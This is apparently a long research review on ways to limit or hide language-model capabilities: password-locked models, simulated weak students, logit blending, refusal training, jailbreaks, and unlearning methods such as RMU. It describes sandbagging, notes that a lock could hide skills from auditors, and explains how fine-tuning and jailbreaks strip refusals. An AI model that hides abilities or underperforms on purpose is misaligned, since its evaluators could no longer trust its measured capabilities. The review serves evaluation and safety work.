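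A cap that makes the model fail hard questions holds up better when questions are repeated, because the model gets them wrong every time. However, the model must recognise which questions are hard for the people it is meant to resemble, and there is little evidence that models can do this well.

Balog and Bakken tested random spoiling on real data by turning right answers into wrong ones with the probability given by the formula. For Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 96.6%, this meant spoiling about 29% of its right answers. The average score then matched the pupils' to within 0.1 percentage points, but the errors did not tend to fall on the questions that real pupils most often got wrong. The researchers ranked the questions by how often the simulated pupils got them right, and did the same for real pupils. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means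 no relationship, was 0.07 for Llama and 0.09 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, compared with 0.85 for a second group of real pupils.

The paper's own method limits what the model can see. The model reads the text, writes down four facts from it, and then answers from those notes without the text. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within 3.1 points of the pupils' average and Llama within 3.7, but GPT-5.4 still missed by 12.9. The rank correlation rose to about 0.3 for Gemini and Llama. Keeping four facts at random from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four most important, so most of the effect seems to come from limiting the number of facts. The method caps the score without changing how well the model reads, so anyone who puts the text back gets the full performance.

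### Failing at one skill and keeping others

Prompting has worked better for switching a skill off than for setting its level. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) divided school mathematics into skills such as fractions and measurement, and told models which skills a simulated student had mastered and which it had forgotten. They tested all 16 combinations of four skills in grade 4 and all eight combinations of three skills in grade 5, using 100 multiple-choice questions per grade.

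The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Apartsin and colleagues measured the typical gap between a model's observed accuracy and the requested profile, which assigned 1 to a mastered skill and 0 to a forgotten one. Instructions alone or examples alone left a gap between 0.46 and 0.59. For comparison, a model that got half of everything right, whatever the profile, would have a gap of 0.5. Instructions and examples together reduced the gap to 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12 in grade 5. Results also varied by model. Claude's accuracy on forgotten skills fell to 7.6% of its normal level in grade 4 and 16.2% in grade 5, while its accuracy on other skills stayed close to normal. GPT-4o still answered 38% of the grade 4 fraction questions correctly when it was supposed to have forgotten fractions.

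Claude got none of those fraction questions right. A pupil who knew no fractions and guessed among the four options would miss 25 questions in a row less than once in a thousand tries. To miss so consistently, a model has to work out the right answer and avoid it. A score well below the guessing rate is therefore evidence that the model has the skill, so a developer who wants to hide a skill completely should aim for the guessing rate.

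The kinds of mistakes a model makes can also reveal that it is underperforming. A prompt in *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) tells the model to "completely forget that you are an AI model". *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't do this, because it cannot "unknow" an expert method it has learned, and that method keeps shaping its answers. The paper calls this the competence paradox.

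*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had seven models play students who held a particular false belief, then gave them feedback. A real student should drop the belief mainly when the feedback addresses it, but the models dropped it at nearly the same rate under every kind of feedback. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that prompts that weaken a model can lower its score but don't reliably produce learners' typical errors. *StudentSim* (2026) cites similar mismatches between simulated and real students in how often they succeed and how they go wrong. These mismatches are a serious fault in a practice partner or a simulated pupil. They matter less to a developer who only wants to keep a skill out of users' hands, although one hint from the user may be enough to bring the skill back.

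### Blending a strong model with a weak one

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, replaced the prompt with a numerical dial. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues ran a strong and a weak model side by side and averaged their logits:

z = (1 − p) × z_weak + p × z_strong

At p = 0 the blend is the weak model, and at p = 1 it is the strong one. The strong models were Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and the weak one was a Llama model with 1 billion that the researchers fine-tuned on wrong solutions written by GPT-4o. Some of these solutions contained a conceptual misunderstanding and others a mistake in carrying out the steps, so that the model would learn plausible errors. To hit a target score, the researchers tested a range of values for p and kept the one whose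 score came closest.

Raising p always brings the blend's next-token predictions closer to the strong model's. This doesn't guarantee that the score rises steadily, but on a set of maths questions the blend kept three, five or seven levels of student in the right order. Prompted models sometimes got the order wrong. When one prompting method varied how much relevant knowledge the prompt contained, the lowest-level students scored highest. The blend's mistakes were still only loosely related to real ones. Its estimates of question difficulty had a correlation of about 0.45 with the real difficulties, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 for the best prompting method.

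The dial has the same weakness as a chess imitator that chooses among moves at random. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the strong model gives the right one a probability of 90% while the weak model gives it 20%. At p = 0.5, the blend gives it 60%, so a user who draws one answer at random from the blend will get the wrong one 40% of the time, while a user who always takes the most likely answer will always get the right one. For the second user, the answer changes from always wrong to always right at a p of about 0.39. A developer who calibrates the dial for one way of choosing answers could therefore miss the target badly if users can switch to another. Anyone who has both models can also leave out the weak one.

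### How a password lock works

Password-locking puts the weaker behaviour into the parameters of a single model. *Password-locked models*, an early post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed using such models to test evaluators, who would receive a model that looks weak but that its builders know is not. The post also points out that a company could use the technique to hide a skill from auditors. A separate program that checked for a password and switched between two models would be easier to build, but it would also be much easier to spot than a lock in the weights, because anyone who saw the code would notice it.

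Greenblatt and colleagues built their locks in three steps. They first made a strong model by fine-tuning a capable one to do a task as well as possible. They then fine-tuned a smaller model to imitate the strong model's answers, because without this step it often made no real attempt at the task. Finally, they went back to the capable model and fine-tuned it on both sets of answers. For problems x from the same collection, the training set contained two kinds of example:

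- x → the weak model's answer
- password + x + password → the strong model's answer

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the examples with weak answers, 80% had a wrong password and 20% had none, so the model had to learn the exact phrase. The researchers did this for four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Model with the lock | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations for unlocking |
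|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

They used 40% of the problems for locking and a separate 30% for trying to undo the lock, and measured the results on another 20%. The remaining 10% went into training the weak model.

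To cap a model at 30% this way, a developer needs a weaker model that scores 30%, and the locked model has to imitate it well. The earlier Redwood post based the cap on task difficulty instead. The task was adding single-digit numbers, with the steps written out. For sums of two to six numbers, the model was trained on correct answers with or without the password. For sums of seven to ten, it was trained on correct answers only with the password. Without it, the written steps left out every number after the sixth. This method trains the model to fail the harder questions, and the developer can choose exactly where the limit falls if the tasks have a clear order of difficulty.

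### Undoing the lock with demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration often restored most of the skill, and 512 worked little better than four. The multiple-choice test took a few hundred demonstrations. Each answer was one of four letters, so it conveyed at most two bits of information. The researchers suggest that the test needed more demonstrations because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

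The models scored close to their password-unlocked level on code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When explaining errors in programs, they scored well below that level if they learned from the reference explanations, but very close to it if they learned from the strong model's own answers. The locked model probably could not imitate the reference explanations well, so the style of a demonstration matters as well as its quality.

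Poor demonstrations restored less of the locked models' performance. After fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own best, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions developers can draw when they test a new model's dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on its predecessor's output, and they give Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 as an example. A cap could seem reliable in such a test just because the predecessor's answers were too poor to restore the hidden skill.

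Demonstrations also unlocked skills they didn't cover. The researchers fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations of good answers from one part of a task and tested them on the other parts. In mathematics, demonstrations from one branch or one level of difficulty unlocked the rest as well as demonstrations from the whole range did. On the multiple-choice test, the effect was usually strong but varied by subject. When they trained one model to underperform on both code and mathematics, demonstrations in one also restored its performance on the other.

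Fine-tuning a model on good answers in one subject tended to unlock the others even when each subject had its own password. The researchers had trained these models to perform poorly whenever a prompt contained the password for a different subject. Separate passwords also made the locks less reliable before any fine-tuning. The models did better than they should have without the right password and worse than they should have with it, particularly when the subjects were hard to tell apart, like levels of difficulty in mathematics. Both problems would matter to a developer who wanted to sell access to one locked skill at a time. A customer who could fine-tune the model on a skill they had paid for might unlock the others without meaning to.

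The model also underperformed on a subject that the researchers had left out of the locking data, and demonstrations from that subject did not unlock the model any faster. The trigger does not have to be a phrase. In one version, the model was strong on mathematics problems in English and weak on the same kind of problem in Spanish with a different notation. A few good examples in Spanish removed the difference.

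Even fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks. This shows that training can weaken a lock even when the training data contains no better answers.

### Undoing the lock with rewards

Someone without good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a good answer, for instance by running a program to see if it works. Reinforcement learning uses such judgements as rewards, and makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rewarded. In one of their methods, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated this process 50 times.

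The method needs the locked model to solve some problems at the start. If the model gets 5% of problems right, 640 attempts produce about 32 correct answers, which make up half of the 64 answers it learns from. If it gets 0.1% right, 640 attempts typically produce one correct answer or none, so it learns almost entirely from wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in writing code and explaining errors, as long as the locked model still succeeded sometimes. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model had learned to be as bad at it as Pythia-1B, which is very bad. It generally failed when the researchers had trained the locked model to produce random tokens. Fine-tuning first on a few answers of middling quality often helped, and the model then reached a high score in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone.

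The addition task in *Password-locked models* was also hard to unlock this way. The models had learned to drop every number after the sixth, so they had no partly correct method to build on. In four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning barely raised accuracy on long sums without the password. The two larger models also lost much of the skill they had shown with the password. The post's author thinks more training and expertise might solve this task, but is confident that someone could build a similar task that reinforcement learning could solve only with an absurd amount of random trial and error.

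A cap on a skill is therefore hardest to remove by training with rewards when the model never succeeds above the limit, even by luck. That protection disappears once someone can supply a few good answers for the model to learn from. Such a cap would be most useful for skills in which the model is better than anyone who might want to unlock them, since none of those people could write the answers.

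### Locks built on purpose and skills hidden by other causes

Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their locks by fine-tuning a finished model, and earlier research had found that fine-tuning tends to make superficial changes that are easy to reverse. To check whether this explained their results, they trained small models, with 18 million parameters, from scratch. Each problem gave the model four digits and the names of functions to apply to them in order. In the weak version of the task, half of the 32 functions left the digits unchanged.

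Some of these models learned the task fully and were locked afterwards. Others were trained on both weak and strong answers from the start, much as Maia-3 learned from weak and strong players. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but they all still unlocked with a small number of examples. Locking a model from the start therefore makes the cap somewhat harder to undo, but falls far short of removing the skill.

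The researchers give several reasons why a skill might be harder to bring out when something other than a password lock hides it. A password lock may depend on a simple rule inside the model, while a natural failure to show a skill could depend on the context in much more complex ways. The locked models had also been trained on excellent answers to the same kind of problem, which probably made such answers easier to bring out. And because the weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, even its poor attempts were a useful starting point for reinforcement learning.

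Roger and Greenblatt warn that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own might influence what it learns from fine-tuning, for example by improving on the training problems but not on others. Password-locked models have no such strategy. Fine-tuning them on one subject easily restores their skill in others, but it may work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. On the other hand, more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, which could make them easier to unlock.

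These reservations matter most to an auditor who wants to know if an unfamiliar model is hiding something. They should give little reassurance to a developer who has capped a model by fine-tuning it to imitate a weaker one, because this is the kind of lock that one good demonstration often removed. The tests may even make such a cap look stronger than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompting, and they advise against using the models to test it.

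### Attempts at more durable locks

Later research has tried to strengthen locks against prompts and fine-tuning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which studied locks on harmful behaviour rather than on skill, tied the behaviour to a password that users were not allowed to type. Variants of the password and some wrong passwords still unlocked the behaviour, raising a measure of dangerous behaviour by 0.14 to 0.55 above the original model's level. Filtering out different spellings of the password did not solve the problem. When the behaviour was tied to a specially learned token instead of a typed phrase, nothing the researchers typed unlocked it. The same approach might give a skill a better lock, but the experiment did not test that.

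*Locket* (2025) compares its own method of locking features with password-locking when a model has two or three locks at once. Password-locking changes all the model's parameters, and the paper suggests that this makes the model forget, so that training it to refuse one feature damages others. Prompts that get past a lock on one feature also still work when the developer has locked other features.

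Neither approach addresses fine-tuning by someone who has the weights. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tries to make fine-tuning harder. The locked model starts out predicting text about as well as the original, but learns more slowly and stops improving sooner. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At the highest of the four rates tested, training the locked model broke down entirely, while the original trained normally.

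The locked model used 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best result as the original model needed to match it. In the tested setup, each token also took a third more computation in the locked model, so the total computation was about 6.4 times as high. The original then improved further, to a result the locked model never matched at any of the four rates. This lock doesn't lower any skill the model already has, so a developer would need to combine it with a cap. If a capped skill comes back after one demonstration, restoring it would still take very little computation, even at six times the amount.

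## Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons, whereas a password-locked model gives a poor answer when the password is missing. Most public chatbots have had some refusal training. It makes a model decline these requests but has little effect on how well the model could answer them.

### Examples and rewards

The simplest training examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate the refusals. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) also describes examples that pair each harmful request with a preferred safe answer and a rejected harmful one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a grader rewards it for refusing when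 it should.

OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with a more elaborate method called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps. A reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer deletes the policy from each example, discards examples with bad answers, and fine-tunes a model on the rest. The fine-tuned model learns to reason about the policy without seeing it. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning.

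None of these methods trains the model on wrong chemistry answers or buggy programs. Refusals read much the same for easy and hard questions, so the model can learn to recognise a forbidden subject and decline without its knowledge of the subject changing. The model even needs some knowledge of chemistry to tell dangerous chemistry questions from harmless ones.

Refusal training works well against direct requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested Olmo 3, a family of open models whose makers released copies from each stage of training. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one test. Fine-tuning on examples reduced this to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and the rate was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. The stages used different data, so the comparison doesn't show why the rate rose. Evidently, though, later training can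 undo some of the earlier improvement.

### A limit on topics

Refusal training gives developers no way to set the level of a skill. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics. Before training, it solved 93.9% of a set of school problems, and afterwards it refused 95.5% of them. If it solved the rest as well as before, its score would be about 4%. A developer who wanted a score of 50% could train the model to refuse a little under half the problems, but it would still answer the others with its full skill. Refusing only the hard problems would come closer to a cap, but as with the simulated pupils, there is little evidence that a model can tell which problems people find hard.

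Refusal training leaves unrelated skills almost unchanged. After Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model to refuse mathematics, it scored 84.6% on questions about social science and the humanities, up from 83.6%. A version trained to refuse biology scored 87.0% on easy competition mathematics, down from 88.5%. The researchers found neither difference significant.

Training a model to refuse selectively is harder within a subject, where harmless questions can look like harmful ones. To account for this, the scoring described in *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a model credit both for declining harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refused everything would do well on the first measure but badly on the second.

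*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI had trained it to judge the user's apparent intent, which is a poor guide when the same information has both good and bad uses.

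OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 to deal with this problem. A grader gives each answer a score for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a general description of common car theft methods, but not practical instructions.

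Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in otherwise identical models, using 620 prompts related to biological risks. The new reward left safety about the same and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point on a four-point scale. When o3 and GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to these prompts, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

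This kind of refusal training comes closest to setting a level, because it limits how much detail an answer contains. The limit depends on a written policy and a grader's reading of it, and it doesn't correspond to any test score. The training also doesn't reward the model for becoming worse at biology.

### The old ability under a thin layer

The most detailed evidence that fine-tuning leaves earlier abilities in place comes from models small enough for researchers to study their inner workings. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues built some models with Tracr, which converts a short program directly into a network's parameters. They trained others on letter strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs.

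In one experiment, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining asked for the number of a's and 0.1% asked for the number of b's. The researchers fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count b's. In one version, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. When they asked the model to count a's again, its accuracy had collapsed. Someone who looked only at its answers would have concluded that it had lost the ability to count a's.

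Jain and colleagues looked for the old ability to count a's in models fine-tuned to count b's. They deleted the neurons that most hindered the old task. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability to count b's. They also trained probes on the activations, which could usually still recover the number of a's from the middle of the network. The probes did noticeably worse only when fine-tuning had used the higher of two learning rates and the model had seldom counted b's in pretraining. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" on top of the old ability.

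Third, they fine-tuned the model to count a's again. Models that had counted b's more often in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. The model that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's but never a's took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

Deleting a handful of neurons could restore the ability even in the setting where relearning was slowest. The old ability saved only a third of the steps there, which would look like partial removal if relearning time were the only measure.

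The researchers repeated the test with models that write short children's stories, fine-tuning the models to stop writing plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in training. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the model that had originally learned to write them and 31% for the other. After 300 steps it was 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the first model had lost its lead. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples. The models' ability to predict stories with twists, a second measure, also recovered quickly, within 30 to 300 steps.

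These models were tiny, and the researchers did not train them to refuse anything. The Llama models that refused mathematics or biology provide more direct evidence. Those models largely regained their original accuracy when Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned them to answer again.

### Refusals in the opening words

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples largely removed the refusals of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also weakened them, though less, so a customer could weaken a model's refusals without intending to.

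A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Refusals usually begin in the same few ways. The chat version of Llama 2 started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests. The researchers found that safety training changed a model's predictions most over the first few tokens. Further into a harmful answer, the model predicted much the same text as it had before safety training.

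The probability of a complete harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose that before training, a model has a 0.9 chance of opening its answer without a refusal, and a 0.9 chance of going on to produce harmful content if it does. The chance of a harmful answer is the product, 0.81. If training reduces the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the product falls to 0.0009. The model now looks safe in ordinary tests, although what it would write after the opening has not changed. In the experiments, the chance of harmful content rose from near zero to more than half once an answer had got past its opening without a refusal.

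The opening of a reply also strongly affects models with no safety training. When the researchers started the base Llama 2 model's replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text that people who say they can't help seldom go on to help.

Refusal training gives a model little reason to change more than how its answers begin. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for one.

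Fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens most, which helps to explain why refusals disappear so quickly. The effect of harmless data varied by dataset and model. The chat version of Llama 2 answered 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 23.4% after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, and 3.3% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Google's Gemma stayed below 3% in both cases. With a limit on how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens, Llama 2's rate after the dialogue summaries was 3.2%. A company that runs the fine-tuning for its customers could impose this limit, but someone who has the weights can leave it out.

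### Attempts at deeper refusals

Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In a test where answers had already begun harmfully, the trained model continued that way less than 5% of the time, down from between 42% and 57%. Its general quality fell slightly: it won 49.5% of comparisons with an older model, down from 51.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break down its refusals.

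Later work extended the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as standard DPO did, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary refusal training has usually faded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a signal already present in the model's activations, which show more clearly that an answer is harmful as the answer gets longer. A developer can use this signal to bring back a refusal.

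Diffusion language models, which fill in the words of an answer over many passes instead of writing from left to right, have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), the words that such a model settled on in the earliest passes had the most influence on whether its answer was safe.

In deliberative alignment, the model reasons about the policy before answering. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones and found that unsafe behaviour remained. They then drew eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the models were failing only some of the time. The unsafe answers also resembled what the model would have written before the training.

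The researchers used this resemblance to choose the safest of the eight answers. This reduced harmful responses by an average of 28% to 35% across three tests, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% in school mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge. The choice of teacher also affected other skills. A 14-billion-parameter student model lost about half its general performance when it learned from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

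Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They wanted refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, don't reduce general ability and can be corrected with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three goals.

Fine-tuning remains the hardest test for refusals. Hossain and colleagues tested three models with seven defences meant to make refusals survive tampering. Most made little difference against full-strength fine-tuning, and two badly damaged the Llama models' general ability. One defence did much better after the researchers adjusted its settings and weakened the attack, reducing one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Refusals in two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were no more durable than in the small ones.

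*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data still causes refusals to collapse in several open models, and presents a restricted form of fine-tuning that preserves them much better. This would help a customer who wants to keep the refusals, but someone who wants to remove them has no reason to use it.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its refusal training, usually through the prompt. Nikolić and colleagues asked how good the resulting answers are. Judging a harmful answer takes expertise, and there is often no unrestricted version of the model to use for comparison. They avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some Llama models not to answer questions on mathematics or biology, and fine-tuned others to refuse them, using about 9,000 to 10,000 examples.

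They also tested refusals that a developer had built in. They rewrote school mathematics problems to mention subjects like bombs, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Because strange wording might itself cause mistakes, they also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions for comparison.

If B is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, then

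jailbreak tax = (B − J)/B

Refusals don't count towards J. A tax of 0 means the answers are as accurate as before, and a tax of 1 means they are all wrong.

The tax varied widely across the eight methods, from almost nothing to 92%. At a tax of 91%, a model that once solved 93.9% of the school problems would solve about 8%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. Methods that substantially rewrote the request tended to have the highest taxes. How often a method got an answer was only weakly related to how accurate its answers were. The tax was no higher on harder mathematics.

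The tax makes some ways around a refusal much less useful, especially to people who can't check the answers. The faulty solutions often looked like proper reasoning with a mistake partway through, which a novice could easily miss. But a cap has to hold against the best method available to a person, and some methods barely reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning the refusal away also largely preserved the models' accuracy, so the errors came from the method used to get around the refusal, not from a loss of skill.

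Anthropic researchers have since found much smaller losses in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mainly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost only 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the question, and the weaker model often failed to understand the disguised version. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger Llama models, though they used different jailbreaks and an older family of models.

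Even after a typical jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when asked normally, so the tax would not have reduced Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5's level. Under the strongest jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues expect future models to keep more of their ability, and advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

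Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, they averaged 21.8% on a set of difficult science questions and 12.0% on a test that mostly required recall. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. The tax may therefore protect long, difficult tasks for longer than it protects knowledge. But its size depends on the model, the task and the jailbreak, so a developer can't use it to cap a model's skill at a chosen level.

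## Unlearning

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge of a forbidden subject in place, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use that knowledge. Unlearning is further training of a finished model, meant to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. If it worked fully, a jailbreak would expose nothing dangerous. Most methods bring test scores on the removed subject close to the guessing rate, but a little more training usually restores most of the lost performance.

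### What to forget and what to keep

Unlearning became a research subject because of privacy law. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company wants its model to be as if it had never been trained on that data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* how the task changes when the aim is to remove a dangerous ability. The developer collects two sets of examples. The *forget set* contains knowledge the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the *retain set* contains knowledge it should keep, such as Wikipedia articles. Neither set has to come from the original training data.

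Ideally, unlearning would produce a model that matches an *oracle*, a model trained from scratch on data with everything about the subject filtered out. Building an oracle for a large model means repeating all of pretraining, so developers look for methods that need less compute.

### Gradient ascent

In ordinary training, the loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 6.9 when p is one in a thousand. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss. *Gradient ascent* adjusts them to raise it on the forget set, which makes the true continuation less probable.

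The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent on its own keeps damaging the model for as long as it runs. Researchers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. This combination, called gradient difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the average losses on the two sets, and α sets how much weight the retained knowledge gets.

Lee and colleagues tried this on a small model that had learned English and Korean from equal amounts of text, with Korean as the forget set. In one run, the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35, while the loss on English rose only from 4.9 to 5.1. A model that spread its probability evenly over its roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5, so this one predicted Korean far worse than uniform guessing would. A gentler method, maximum entropy, trains the model towards even probabilities on the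 forget set. It left the loss on Korean at 12.4.

Gradient difference gave the researchers little control over how much skill the model lost. In another experiment, the forget set was multiplication and division problems, which the model originally got right 87% of the time. At a learning rate of 7 millionths, accuracy was still 83%, but at 8 millionths it was 1.5%. A developer who wanted to hold accuracy at 50% would have had to look for a learning rate between those two.

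### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that works on a model's activations instead of its predictions. According to the forum post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, RMU scrambles the activations on hazardous text and leaves them unchanged on other text.

RMU uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other. When a copy reads a text, the activations at a chosen layer form a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. M_updated(t) is the vector at token t in the copy under training, and M_frozen(t) is the vector in the frozen copy. Before training starts, the developer draws a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed throughout. The forget loss is

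L_forget = average over forget texts of (1/n) Σ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

The sum runs over the n tokens of a text. The double bars with the 2 stand for squared length, which here is the sum of the squared differences between two vectors. The number c sets the length of the target vector c·u. Reducing this loss pushes every token of a hazardous text towards the same large vector, whatever the token was. The retain loss keeps the activations on other text close to the originals:

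L_retain = average over retain texts of (1/n) Σ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

Training minimises the weighted sum

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

For Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 with α set to 1,200. They changed parameters only in that layer and the two before it.

An earlier version pushed the activations in a direction representing a novice's answers, but random directions worked just as well. The researchers concluded that the method works by making the activations too large for later layers to process. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* adds that scrambling the activations lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

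### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues tested RMU on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions that cost over $200,000 to develop. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A public test of dangerous facts would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one part of them. They kept 122 of the more sensitive biology questions private. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for more sensitive ones.

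The researchers used RMU on biology and cybersecurity knowledge in three models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU measures general knowledge, and two of its subjects are also shown separately.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65 → 45 |
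| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80 → 58 |

All three models ended within ten points of the guessing rate and lost only one or two points on general knowledge. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The most effective of them left the biology score at 43.8% and lowered the general knowledge score by seven points.

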